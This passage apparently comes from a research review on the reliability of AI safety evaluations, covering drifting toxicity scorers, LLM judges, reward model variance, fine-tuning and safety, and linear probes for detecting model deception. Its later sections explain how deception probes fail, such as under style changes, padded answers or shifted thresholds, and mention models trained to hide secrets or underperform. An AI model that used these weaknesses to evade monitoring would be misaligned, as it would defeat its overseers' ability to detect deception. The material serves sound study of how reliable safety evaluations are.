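Thirteen models' scores changed, and there were 24 changes of rank. Microsoft's model dropped two places even though its score stayed the same, because other models moved past it. The largest score change was only 1.7 points, but many models' scores were so close that it moved one model 12 places. The least toxic models kept roughly the same positions. HELM had existed for only about six months at the time, so the problem can arise within months.

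The same fault can make a new safety technique look effective. Researchers often score their own method and copy the scores of older methods from earlier papers. If the scorer now gives lower toxicity scores than it did for those papers, the new method will appear less toxic even if it does nothing. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs from one method a few months after its publication, its expected maximum toxicity (the highest score among 25 responses to each prompt, averaged across prompts) fell from 33.2% to 23.6%.

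They recommend that researchers publish the responses as well as the scores, record the date of scoring, and rescore older responses before comparing scores. Researchers who run a continuing benchmark should keep a control set of texts and score it every time they add a new model. If the control scores change, they need to rescore all the earlier models. The examples above suggest that the control set has to be diverse, because a set without foreign names or technical terms could have missed some of the largest changes.

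A commercial language model used as a judge can cause the same problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) left proprietary models out of its tests partly because providers often update or withdraw them without notice. An evaluator can avoid this by using an open-weight judge and keeping a copy of it.

### Judges and human labels

When rescoring shows that two scorers disagree, independent labels are needed to tell which is right. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compares four automated scorers, including Llama Guard 3, with human labels on 6,642 responses. (The paper also gives the total as 6,442, but its breakdown adds up to 6,642.) The responses came from four open-weight models under adversarial testing, in which someone tries to make a model give a harmful answer. People rated each response from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or higher counted as harmful.

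To compare the scorers fairly, the researchers selected 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper gives the scorers' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another, both far below what earlier validation studies had found. Moving the threshold between safe and unsafe didn't help much, because the scorers gave similar scores to harmful and harmless responses.

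How the responses were chosen explains part of this. Labelling is expensive, and most responses in adversarial tests are obvious refusals, so the researchers labelled only those that another automated scorer had already flagged as harmful. The sample therefore lacked the easy negatives that raise a judge's accuracy in ordinary validation. Humans agreed that only 1,437 of the flagged responses (22%) were harmful.

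A judge's measured accuracy can depend heavily on which responses it is tested on. Suppose, as an invented example, that a test produces 1,000 difficult responses and 9,000 plain refusals. A judge that is right about 55% of the difficult responses and 99% of the refusals has an overall accuracy of 94.6%. A validation study covering all the responses could correctly report 94.6%, and a study of only the flagged, difficult ones 55%. The 55% figure is more relevant when a safety score depends on the flagged cases, as an attack success rate does, but it shouldn't be quoted as the accuracy of judges in general.

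The labels are also open to some disagreement. The human raters counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would have failed. A scorer that correctly applied a different definition could therefore be marked wrong. The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of their harmful-or-harmless labels, so careless labelling is unlikely to explain results this close to chance.

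Using several judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A majority vote of three judges that are each right 80% of the time is right about 90% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 80% of the time if they all make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* contains evidence of shared mistakes. Three of the scorers judged 51% to 59% of all responses correctly, but only 17% to 30% of those that every other scorer got wrong. For several kinds of request, the scorers were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels.

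Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant got their best results from a panel that combined Command R Plus, the judge least affected by superficial changes, with two judges that had opposite preferences about order. This panel was steadier than a panel of all the large models or one of all the small models, but apologies and order still affected it. Verma and colleagues found that averaging six judges did no better than using the best single judge. An evaluator who looks only at agreement within a panel could easily mistake a shared bias for reliability.

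### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

An evaluator who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can correct the overall score with simple arithmetic. *Sensitivity* is the share of unsafe responses that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of safe responses that it passes. Suppose 10% of a model's responses are unsafe, and the judge has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Out of 100 responses, it flags 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and 9 of the 90 safe ones. The observed unsafe rate is 17% rather than the true 10%, and more than half of the flagged responses are safe.

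In general, the observed rate is

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.17 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.90 − 1), or 0.07/0.70, which gives the true rate of 10%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. The formula corrects the total but doesn't identify which of the 17 flagged responses are actually unsafe.

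*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the observed rate by the judge's precision (the share of flagged responses that are truly unsafe). In the example, precision is 8/17, or 47%, and the corrected rate is 8%. This removes the false alarms but doesn't add back the two unsafe responses the judge missed. The corrected rate is too low whenever the judge misses unsafe responses.

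Precision also depends on how common unsafe responses are. If 1% of responses were unsafe, only about 7% of the responses flagged by the same judge would be unsafe. Precision measured on a test set with many harmful responses would therefore be much too high for a model that seldom produces them.

The fuller correction is sensitive to errors in its inputs. If the judge passed 90 of the 100 safe responses used to estimate its specificity, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 96%. With an observed rate of 17% and a sensitivity of 80%, the corrected rate could then be anywhere from 2% to 17%. A specificity of 80% would give an impossible corrected rate of −5%, because a judge with that specificity should flag at least 20% of responses.

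Correction also magnifies sampling error. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if 75 out of 150 attempts succeed, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. Dividing by 0.70, as in the example, widens the margin on either side from about 8 points to about 12, even if the evaluator knows the judge's error rates exactly.

The correction is almost useless for a judge whose accuracy is close to chance. It divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which equals twice the accuracy minus 1 on a set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe responses. The divisor is therefore 0.14 at 57% accuracy and 0.06 at 53%, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes about 7 points at 57% accuracy and 17 points at 53%.

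The most serious difficulty is that the judge's error rates may have been measured on different responses from the ones being scored. A judge might pass every plain refusal but only 60% of safe answers that discuss a dangerous topic. Its specificity is then 90% for a model whose safe responses are three-quarters plain refusals, and 70% for a model whose safe responses are one-quarter plain refusals. If 10% of each model's responses are unsafe and the judge catches 80% of them, the observed unsafe rates are 17% and 35%. An evaluator who applied the first model's specificity to both would report corrected rates of 10% and 36%, although the true rate is 10% for both.

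In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one scorer's accuracy on responses to plain requests, with no attempt at evasion, was 45% with Llama-3.1-8B and 58% with Gemma-27B. Accuracy also varied with the subject of the request. Error rates from a published validation study may therefore be wrong for a new model, topic or kind of test, and using them to correct scores can introduce a false difference.

The safest way to estimate the judge's error rates is to have humans label a random sample of each model's responses from the evaluation, including responses the judge passed as well as those it flagged. Labelling only the flagged responses measures the judge's precision but not how many cases it missed.

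## Retraining with a different seed or differently prepared data

An evaluator who keeps a copy of an open-weight scorer can keep using the same one, but another team that trains a scorer from the same data will usually get a slightly different one. Training depends on a random seed, which can set the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Scorers from two training runs can have the same test accuracy and still score many individual items differently.

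Two equally accurate classifiers can still disagree on individual items. If each gets 10% of verdicts wrong, their disagreement can range from none, when they make the same mistakes, to 20% of items, when they have no mistakes in common.

Retrained classifiers can differ because the training data often fit several rules equally well. For example, every safe response in the data might refuse the request and contain no instructions, while every unsafe one contains instructions and no refusal. A classifier that detects refusals and one that detects instructions would both label every response correctly, including test data from the same source. But they would label a response differently if it refused and then gave the instructions anyway. The starting weights or the order of the examples may determine which rule the classifier learns. Data cleaning can have the same effect. Deleting very long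 responses, for instance, may remove the few mixed cases that would have ruled out one of the rules.

The problem affects anything that learns from examples, including the probes and sparse autoencoders discussed in the next two sections. Researchers have studied it closely in reward models.

### What a reward model learns

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward. Developers use these numbers to train chatbots towards responses that people like, and evaluators can use them as scores. The training data consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. The model's two rewards imply a probability for that preference:

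P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Training adjusts the model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard formula, in which the penalty for each pair is −log of the probability the model assigns to the human's choice.

If A gets a reward of 2 and B gets 1, the difference is 1 and the probability is 0.73. Rewards of 7 and 6 give the same probability and the same penalty, 0.31. The training data therefore can't determine the general level of the rewards. The level can even vary from prompt to prompt, because training only compares responses to the same prompt.

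The variance of raw rewards can greatly overstate how much reward models disagree. If one model gives responses A and B rewards of 2 and 1, and another gives them 7 and 6, the sample variance of the rewards for A is 12.5, even though both models rank A above B. The difference in level does matter when there is a fixed pass mark, such as 5, because the first model would fail both responses and the second would pass both.

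### Ten reward heads on one base

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, measured how much rewards varied across ten reward models. They first trained Gemma-2B-IT, a small open-weight chat model, on about 50,000 preference pairs from eight public datasets. The last layer of a reward model, called the head, computes the reward as a weighted sum of the network's internal values. Banerjee and colleagues then attached nine more heads, froze the rest of the network, and trained all ten heads on the same data.

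The ten heads then scored responses from four test sets. The variance of the ten rewards for a preferred response ranged from 3 to 14 and averaged more than 4 in every set. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024), which appears to describe the same ten heads, gives median variances from 3.81 on chat to 5.14 on safety. On its reward scale of 1 to 20, a variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2.

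The heads might differ only by a constant offset, so Banerjee and colleagues also calculated the variance of the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' scores, where any such offset cancels out. That variance was also substantial, and they concluded that the heads had learned different preferences.

The check does rule out constant offsets as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show how often the heads chose different responses. Two invented sets of reward differences from five heads illustrate this:

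| Preferred minus rejected | Variance | Heads that choose the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.5 | 0 of 5 |
| −0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.04 | 2 of 5 |

In the top row, the strength of the preference varies a lot between heads, but they all rank the same response higher. The share of pairs on which two heads rank different responses higher would measure disagreement directly.

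It is also unclear how well the ten heads represent ten separately trained models. They share a base and saw the same examples in the same order, so they probably differ less than models trained separately from the start. But their training was short, and with the published settings (2,060 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001), each weight could move by only about 0.01. Software commonly starts such a layer with random weights of about that size, so some of the disagreement may be left over from the starting values and might have shrunk with longer training. The variances of 3 to 14 could therefore underestimate or overestimate the variance from full retraining.

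Saving training time is a good reason to share a base. Training the single reward model took 51 hours on four graphics processors, and training the ten heads took another seven hours.

### Comparing which response each model picks

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports a stronger test of disagreement, comparing the choices of 25 reward models that were about equally accurate on data like their training data. Each model chose the best of 16 responses to a prompt, in one task that asked for summaries and another that asked for helpful answers.

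Some of the reward models shared a pretraining seed, meaning they came from the same run of training on general text, before any preference data. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses more than half the time, on both tasks and at every model size. Two models choosing at random would differ 94% of the time, so the reward models agreed much more often than chance, but far less often than their similar accuracy suggests.

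Choosing the same response out of 16 is a demanding test of agreement between reward models. If the best two responses are almost equally good, two models can rank different ones first while agreeing about nearly every other comparison. Differences in overall reward level don't affect the result, because adding a constant to all 16 rewards doesn't change which is highest.

Reward models with the same pretraining seed agreed substantially more often than those with different pretraining seeds. This supports the suspicion that using ten heads on one base model understates the variation.

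Disagreement also grew when the researchers trained a language model to earn high rewards from one of the reward models. The language model became closely fitted to that reward model's preferences, including its mistakes. Scoring a chatbot with the reward model used to train it therefore tends to inflate its score, and a separately trained reward model may score the same responses lower.

### Retraining the evaluated model

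In these comparisons, the responses stayed the same and only the scorer changed. When developers retrain the evaluated model, the responses change, and two different scores may both be correct because they measure different models.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of variation in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, and earlier studies had found that even harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on versions of two general question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, that contained no safety-related questions. They repeated every run with five seeds. After each of five passes through the data, they gave the model the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench and measured the share it fulfilled, using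 the same scorer throughout.

The largest gap between seeds was for Llama after four passes through Dolly, which scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Some of this gap may be sampling noise, since it is the widest of many comparisons and a single model's scores also varied between repeated runs at a temperature of 0.7. But scores also differed between seeds at temperature zero, where little other than the training seed could explain the difference.

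The study's main conclusion didn't depend on the seed, since fine-tuning on Dolly or Alpaca made both models substantially more harmful than the originals in every case. Temperature had a smaller and less certain effect. The fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher who fine-tuned only one model might have found the opposite.

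Preparing the training data differently had a larger effect than changing the seed. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones written by Llama. Models fine-tuned on these answers were much less harmful than those fine-tuned on the original answers, and after one pass through the altered Dolly data they were slightly safer than Llama before fine-tuning. Someone who has a model rewrite answers to tidy a dataset could therefore change a safety result unintentionally.

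Seeds also affected a measure of political values in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which trained three models in five ways on corpora with eleven political mixtures, using three seeds. The agreement score's typical standard deviation across seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and training method. All three seeds still reproduced the study's general finding that training amplified the imbalance in a lopsided corpus.

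Whether training raises or lowers a model's score can even depend on the run. Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 copies of GPT-2, a small, older language model, to score higher on their ten reward heads, then scored every copy with the same larger reward model. About 29% of the copies scored lower than the model they had started from. When training gave less weight to rewards on which the heads disagreed, the share fell to 5%, while the average score hardly changed. Each score came from a sample of prompts, so sampling noise contributed to these percentages.

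How much this variation matters depends on the claim. A company about to release one fine-tuned model needs that model's score, and the scores other seeds would have produced are irrelevant. A researcher who claims that a certain dataset makes models less safe is describing a training procedure, so one trained model is weak evidence.

If the evaluated model and the scorer have both changed, an evaluator can separate the effects by saving the responses of each version of the model and scoring them with each version of the scorer. In this invented example, the percentages are rates of unsafe responses:

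| | Old scorer | Retrained scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 26% |
| Retrained model | 29% | 35% |

Someone who replaced the model and the scorer at once would see only the total rise, from 20% to 35%. The full table splits that rise into nine points from the model and six from the scorer.

### Running every defensible preparation of the data

The choice of seed is arbitrary, but people have reasons for how they prepare data. They may drop rare groups to protect privacy, or sort ages into bands to make the results easier to explain. In a multiverse analysis, a method psychologists introduced in 2016, researchers run the analysis with every defensible combination of such choices and report the whole distribution of results.

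*Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes four steps for a multiverse analysis. The analyst lists the decisions that could have gone differently, finds legitimate alternatives for each, removes combinations that make no sense, and runs the analysis on the rest. The 48 configurations in *SafetyRepro* form a small multiverse of prompts, sampling settings and scoring rules.

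Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, applied the method to fairness, using much simpler models than chatbots. Their models predict from census data whether Americans on low incomes have public health insurance. The researchers varied nine decisions:

| Decision | Number of options |
|---|---|
| Leave out race, sex or both as predictors | 4 |
| Drop some racial groups from the training data | 5 |
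| Rescale numerical data | 2 |
| Sort ages into bands | 4 |
| Sort incomes into bands | 4 |
| How to turn categories into numbers | 2 |
| Type of model | 4 |
| How to divide people between training and test data | 4 |
| Cut-off that turns a predicted probability into a yes or no | 3 |

The options give 61,440 combinations. For each combination and racial group, the researchers calculated the share of insured people the model correctly identified and the share of uninsured people it wrongly counted as insured. The fairness score is the largest gap between any two groups on either share. A score of 0 means that both shares are the same for every group, and 1 is the worst possible score.

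The scores covered the entire range from 0 to 1. Accuracy ranged from 42% to 72% and was only weakly related to fairness, so a developer who chose the most accurate model would have learned little about how fair it was.

Two decisions accounted for most of the variation. How people were divided between training and test data explained 37.5% of the variance by itself, and the cut-off explained 8.1%. Their combination explained another 31.3%, because the effect of a cut-off depended on how the researchers divided the data. Every other decision or combination explained less than 1%. The pattern was very similar when Simson and colleagues repeated the whole analysis with five seeds.

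How the data was split mattered surprisingly much, perhaps partly because some groups were very small. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, which would be three people in a test set of 30,000. If only one of them had insurance, the model would identify either 0% or 100% of the group's insured members, and that one person could push the fairness score to 1. The split determines the test set as well as the training data, so some of the variation attributed to model design may come from changing the test set.

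In a second analysis, Simson and colleagues kept each trained model and its predictions and changed only the evaluation. They compared racial groups separately or merged all minorities into one, included or excluded certain groups, and used the full test data or one of six subsets, which gave 28 ways to evaluate each model. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 under the original evaluation and a perfect 0 under another. The researchers warn that a dishonest developer could make a discriminatory model look fair by choosing a favorable evaluation, a practice they call "fairness hacking".

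The most extreme results in a multiverse analysis depend on which options the analyst includes. Simson and colleagues included the option of excluding racial groups because people do this, but they strongly discourage it. Linde and colleagues point out that selecting the options can itself influence the result, and they recommend registering the most important combinations in advance. They also want analysts to report combinations that fail to run, which published papers usually leave out.

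A multiverse analysis can also strengthen a finding. Linde and colleagues reanalysed a study that had found more news coverage of China in countries that trade more with it. They ran 144 combinations of six decisions, and the estimated effect was positive in every one, although some uncertainty intervals included zero.

Ranking the decisions by importance is harder than describing the spread. Simson and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts the fairness score from the choices, then divided up the variance of its predictions. Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026) show in *Pinpointing Pivot Points* that this method can rank the choices in the wrong order. In a simulation, two choices each moved accuracy by 5 points and a third moved it by 4, yet the method ranked the third as the most important. They propose comparing only combinations that differ in a single choice, which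 requires no fitted model. They didn't recompute the health insurance results, but the two methods gave the same order on two published multiverses when both counted interactions. The data division and the cut-off lead by enough that they would probably still rank highest.

Averages can also hide a rare but serious effect. In another simulation by Rewolinski and colleagues, one of twelve choices reduced accuracy by 30 points in 32 of 4,096 combinations and had no effect in the rest. That choice ranked last by average effect and first by largest effect. Ranking by largest effect is more useful to an evaluator who wants to rule out a rare failure.

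A full multiverse is practical with small models but not with large ones. Simson and colleagues found that a random 1% of their combinations, about 614, was enough to identify the few important decisions, though not to rank the minor ones. Banerjee and colleagues needed 51 hours on four processors to train one reward model, so 614 such runs would take about three and a half years on the same hardware.

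## Probes trained on a model's internal activations

A scorer that reads only a model's text can miss a convincing lie, so some researchers look for deception in the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. Each token has a few thousand activations at each layer. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on these activations, usually one that computes a weighted sum of them. Like a reward model, a probe can change when someone retrains it. Its builder also has to choose which activations to use and how to combine them.

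### Building a deception probe

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used probing method. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) built on it using Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model.

The probe's builder starts with contrasting examples. The software feeds the model a statement such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal" as if the model had written it, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. The statement is the same both times, so any difference in the activations must come from the instruction. The builder has to choose the wording of the instructions and the set of statements. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) instead used a model's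 responses in role-playing scenarios, with each response labelled honest or deceptive by another model.

Researchers also have to choose which layer and tokens to use. Natarajan and colleagues mostly used layer 20 and left out the last five tokens of each statement, so that the probe couldn't simply learn whether the statement was true. Yoo and Skapars averaged over the whole response at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, used only the response's last token and picked the layer that worked best for each model.

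People who build probes often normalise each activation by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. For new responses, they can reuse the mean and standard deviation of the training data, as Yoo and Skapars did, or recalculate them from the new responses. Recalculating removes any shift that affects every new response equally, but it can also remove signs of deception, so that a batch of only deceptive responses would get the same average score as a batch of only honest ones.

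A fitting method such as logistic regression then finds a list of weights w, called a direction, and a constant b. The score of a list of activations h is

s = w·h + b

where w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the products. With two activations, h = (1.5, 0.5), w = (2, −1) and b = −1, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 1, or 1.5. The sigmoid function turns this into a probability of 82%. With a few hundred examples and thousands of activations, many directions can separate the training data perfectly. Which one the builder gets depends partly on the size of the penalty that the fitting method puts on large weights.

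A response has many tokens, so the builder also has to combine their scores into one. Suppose four tokens score −1 and a fifth scores 6. The average is 0.4 and the maximum is 6. If the model pads the same answer with five more tokens that score −1, the average falls to −0.3, but the maximum stays at 6. With an alarm threshold of zero, a probe that averages would flag the lie in the original answer but not in the padded one.

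Finally, the builder sets the threshold, often by scoring a set of harmless texts and choosing the value that only 1% or 5% of the scores exceed. The threshold therefore depends on which harmless texts the builder uses.

### A steady ranking with unsteady alarms

Researchers usually report a probe's performance as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of deceptive responses caught against the share of honest responses wrongly flagged, at every threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing.

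Suppose four honest responses score −2, −1, 0 and 1, and four deceptive ones score 0.5, 2, 3 and 4. The deceptive response scores higher in 15 of the 16 possible pairs of one honest and one deceptive response, so AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94. The table shows the effect of changing every score by the same amount while keeping the threshold at 1.5.

| Change to every score | AUROC | Honest responses flagged | Deceptive responses caught |
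|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| +2 | 0.94 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| −2 | 0.94 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

A new topic or format could add the same vector d to the activations of every response. Every score from a linear probe with weights w would then change by w·d. The order of the responses would stay the same, and so would AUROC, but verdicts based on a fixed threshold can change.

The threshold is also easy to get wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving replicated the work in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%. AUROC could not have revealed the problem, because moving the threshold doesn't change the probe's scores.

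Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured how well a threshold carries over to new text. Their probes detect harmful prompts instead of deception, but they set the thresholds in the same way. They chose each threshold to flag 5% of harmless instructions from Dolly, a curated dataset. Across four chat models, the same thresholds flagged 12.4% to 19.8% of harmless messages in ToxicChat and 15.2% to 25.6% in WildChat, two collections of messages from real chatbot users.

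They set each threshold on only 200 Dolly prompts, which made it imprecise, but they calculate that chance alone would rarely push the false-alarm rate above about 9%. The probes' harmless training examples also included Dolly prompts, which got lower scores than real users' messages and pulled the threshold down. Setting the threshold on ToxicChat messages brought the false-alarm rate on other ToxicChat messages back to around 5%.

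The best threshold can vary even more between datasets. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), it ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 for a classifier of malicious prompts, compared with the usual default of 0.5.

A new threshold helps only if a probe's scores still separate harmful from harmless cases. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), five probes had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on the original test, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on a set of closely matched harmful and harmless cases. At the original thresholds, each probe flagged 48 to 69 of the 70 harmless cases. The probes still made many errors when the researchers chose new thresholds from similar pairs.

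### Which training choices matter most

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes to find out which of four choices affected AUROC most. They used analysis of variance, which divides the variation in a result among its possible causes. They ran the analysis on Gemma 2 9B and then on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Choice | Range of options | Share of variance, Gemma | Share of variance, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
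| Honest and dishonest instructions | Pairs covering many kinds of deception and wordings | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | Three layers (20, 25 and 31 in Gemma) | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training statements | The original set and 11 new ones | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | Five selections, such as the first ten or all but the last five | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Unexplained | | 23.6% | 18.4% |

According to the method description, the test set had 150 responses, half of them deceptive. The responses came from three of the study's ten deception datasets: a fictional scenario with an incentive to lie, a game about convincing the user of a claim, and plain instructions to deceive.

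Each factor's share of the variance depends heavily on the range of options tested. Suppose AUROC has a standard deviation of 10 points across instructions and 2 points across layers. The variances are 100 and 4, so the instructions account for 96% of the total. If the researchers add layers where the probe hardly works, and the standard deviation across layers rises to 10 points, the instructions account for only 50%, although their effect hasn't changed.

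The study's instructions varied widely. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 57 pairs, on subjects ranging from white lies to forgery. Seven were controls for behaviour that isn't deceptive, such as joking or protecting privacy. If the analysis included the controls, part of the 70.6% comes from probes that nobody would use to detect deception. The result therefore doesn't show that 70.6% of the difference between two sensible deception probes is due to their instructions.

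Across the ten datasets, the default instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single pair, chosen on the 150 test responses, raised this to 0.721. Choosing the best pair separately for each dataset gave 0.797, but that figure is optimistic because the researchers used the test results to make the choice. The probe that scored best on one half of a dataset also scored best on the other half in 45% of trials, compared with about 6% expected by chance with 16 probes.

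The largest gain was on a set of questions that pressure the model to lie about known facts. AUROC rose from 0.374 with the default instructions to 0.697 with instructions about lying under pressure. At 0.374, honest responses usually received higher deception scores than deceptive ones. In one case, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson told the truth about an aircraft fault, and the default probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may classify honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

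The analysis of 2,000 probes can't show the effect of choices that its researchers kept fixed. Yoo and Skapars varied one of these choices by limiting the probe to certain principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most. A probe that used all the activations had an AUROC of 0.706 on reports about insider trading and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance in tests. Probes limited to about 15 components reached 0.929 and 0.832. Choosing those components required labelled responses from the new datasets, so the higher figures are upper bounds. They still show that a choice the analysis kept fixed can change AUROC by more than 0.2.

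### Pirates, robots and poets

Kumar's study tested whether a change in response style would make a probe less accurate. It used four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once instructed to be honest and once to give a false answer. Probes trained on some of these answers had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on the rest. Kumar then told the models to answer in eight styles, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive responses in each.

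| Model | Average AUROC over eight styles | Worst style | Best style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.652 | 0.499 (pirate) | 0.820 (formal) |
| 4B | 0.759 | 0.542 (robotic) | 0.865 (Shakespearean) |
| 12B | 0.609 | 0.566 (sarcastic) | 0.672 (pirate) |
| 27B | 0.485 | 0.429 (robotic) | 0.544 (pirate) |

For the 27B model, the probe did no better than guessing. Kumar attributes this to larger models following style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the superficial cues the probe had learned.

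Kumar then added answers in four of the styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic) to the probes' training data for the 4B and 27B models. On the other four styles, the new probes had an average AUROC of 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the collapse, rather than the size of the model.

The varied training data account for only a small part of the 27B probe's rise in average AUROC from 0.485 to 0.983. In the second experiment, Kumar also moved the probe from layer 27 to layer 34, where a probe trained only on the plain answers already averaged 0.921 on the same four styles. Most of the recovery therefore came with the change of layer, and the varied training added 0.062. The gain for the 4B model was similar, from 0.916 to 0.979. Since the 27B and 4B models did about equally well without varied training data in this experiment,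 the apparent weakness of larger models may be due largely to the choice of layer.

This also limits what a builder can learn from the 2.7% figure for layers in Natarajan and colleagues' analysis, because two layers can give nearly the same AUROC on familiar text and very different results after a change of style. Kumar chose layer 27 because it did best on the plain answers. The probe's AUROC on those answers rounded to 1.000, so the clean test couldn't reveal the problem.

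It is also unclear whether these probes detect deception. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive responses, the model had been told to lie but gave the correct answer anyway. The probes ranked these responses just as well as the real lies, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for both. They could equally be detecting an intention to deceive or the instruction to lie.

Cooney and colleagues tested probes on lies that don't depend on an instruction. They trained models to keep a secret, such as a belief about the user's gender, and deny it when asked. A probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type fell to about 50% balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged), which is chance. A new probe, trained on the model's answers to follow-up questions about whether it had lied, reached 65%. These results fit the suspicion that the older probe relies on the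 instruction, though training may also have changed the models' activations in other ways.

### Averaged directions

Instead of fitting w by logistic regression, a builder can average the differences between paired examples. For a question x with one answer y+ that shows a behaviour and another answer y− that doesn't, the direction is

v = average of [h(x, y+) − h(x, y−)] over all questions

Researchers often use v as a *steering vector*, which they add to a model's activations to encourage the behaviour.

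Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how quickly this average stabilises as pairs are added. Using layer 13 of Llama 2 7B and 36 datasets about a model's behaviour and personality, Braun compared directions from small random samples with one from 500 pairs. The comparison used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. With 100 pairs, the similarity was above 0.9 for most datasets, and with 150 it was above 0.95.

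Two independent teams would agree less closely than these figures suggest, because Braun drew the small samples from the same 500 pairs they were compared with. If the differences vary independently around a common average, a similarity of 0.9 between 100 pairs and the full 500 implies a similarity of about 0.76 between two separate samples of 100.

Different teams can also find the same direction even though it is unreliable. Suppose the difference along some direction is +1 for 60% of questions and −1 for the other 40%. With enough data, the average will be close to 0.2, so every team will find the same direction, but it will be wrong for 40% of questions.

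Real datasets show similar failures. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that, on several datasets, steering pushed the model away from the intended behaviour for almost half the inputs. The answer format was part of the cause. Steering worked better on some datasets when the intended answer was A, and on others when it was B, even though the training data contained both equally often. In Braun's tests, steering pushed the model the wrong way on 3% to 50% of inputs, depending on the dataset.

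Braun found that directions settled faster on datasets where steering worked well, because the differences within individual pairs were more alike. But fast settling does not guarantee reliable steering. When each training prompt included an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour but no answer, ten pairs were enough for a similarity above 0.95 on most datasets, probably because the same instructions appeared in every pair and added much the same difference each time. The resulting vectors steered the model no more reliably than the others.

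The prompt format also changed the direction. Braun compared seven formats, and directions for the same behaviour had similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. Two teams could each collect enough data to get a stable direction and still get nearly perpendicular directions because they used different prompt formats.

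## Features found by sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Unlike a probe, it doesn't require researchers to choose a behaviour and collect labelled examples of it first. They work out what each direction, or *feature*, responds to after the SAE is trained.

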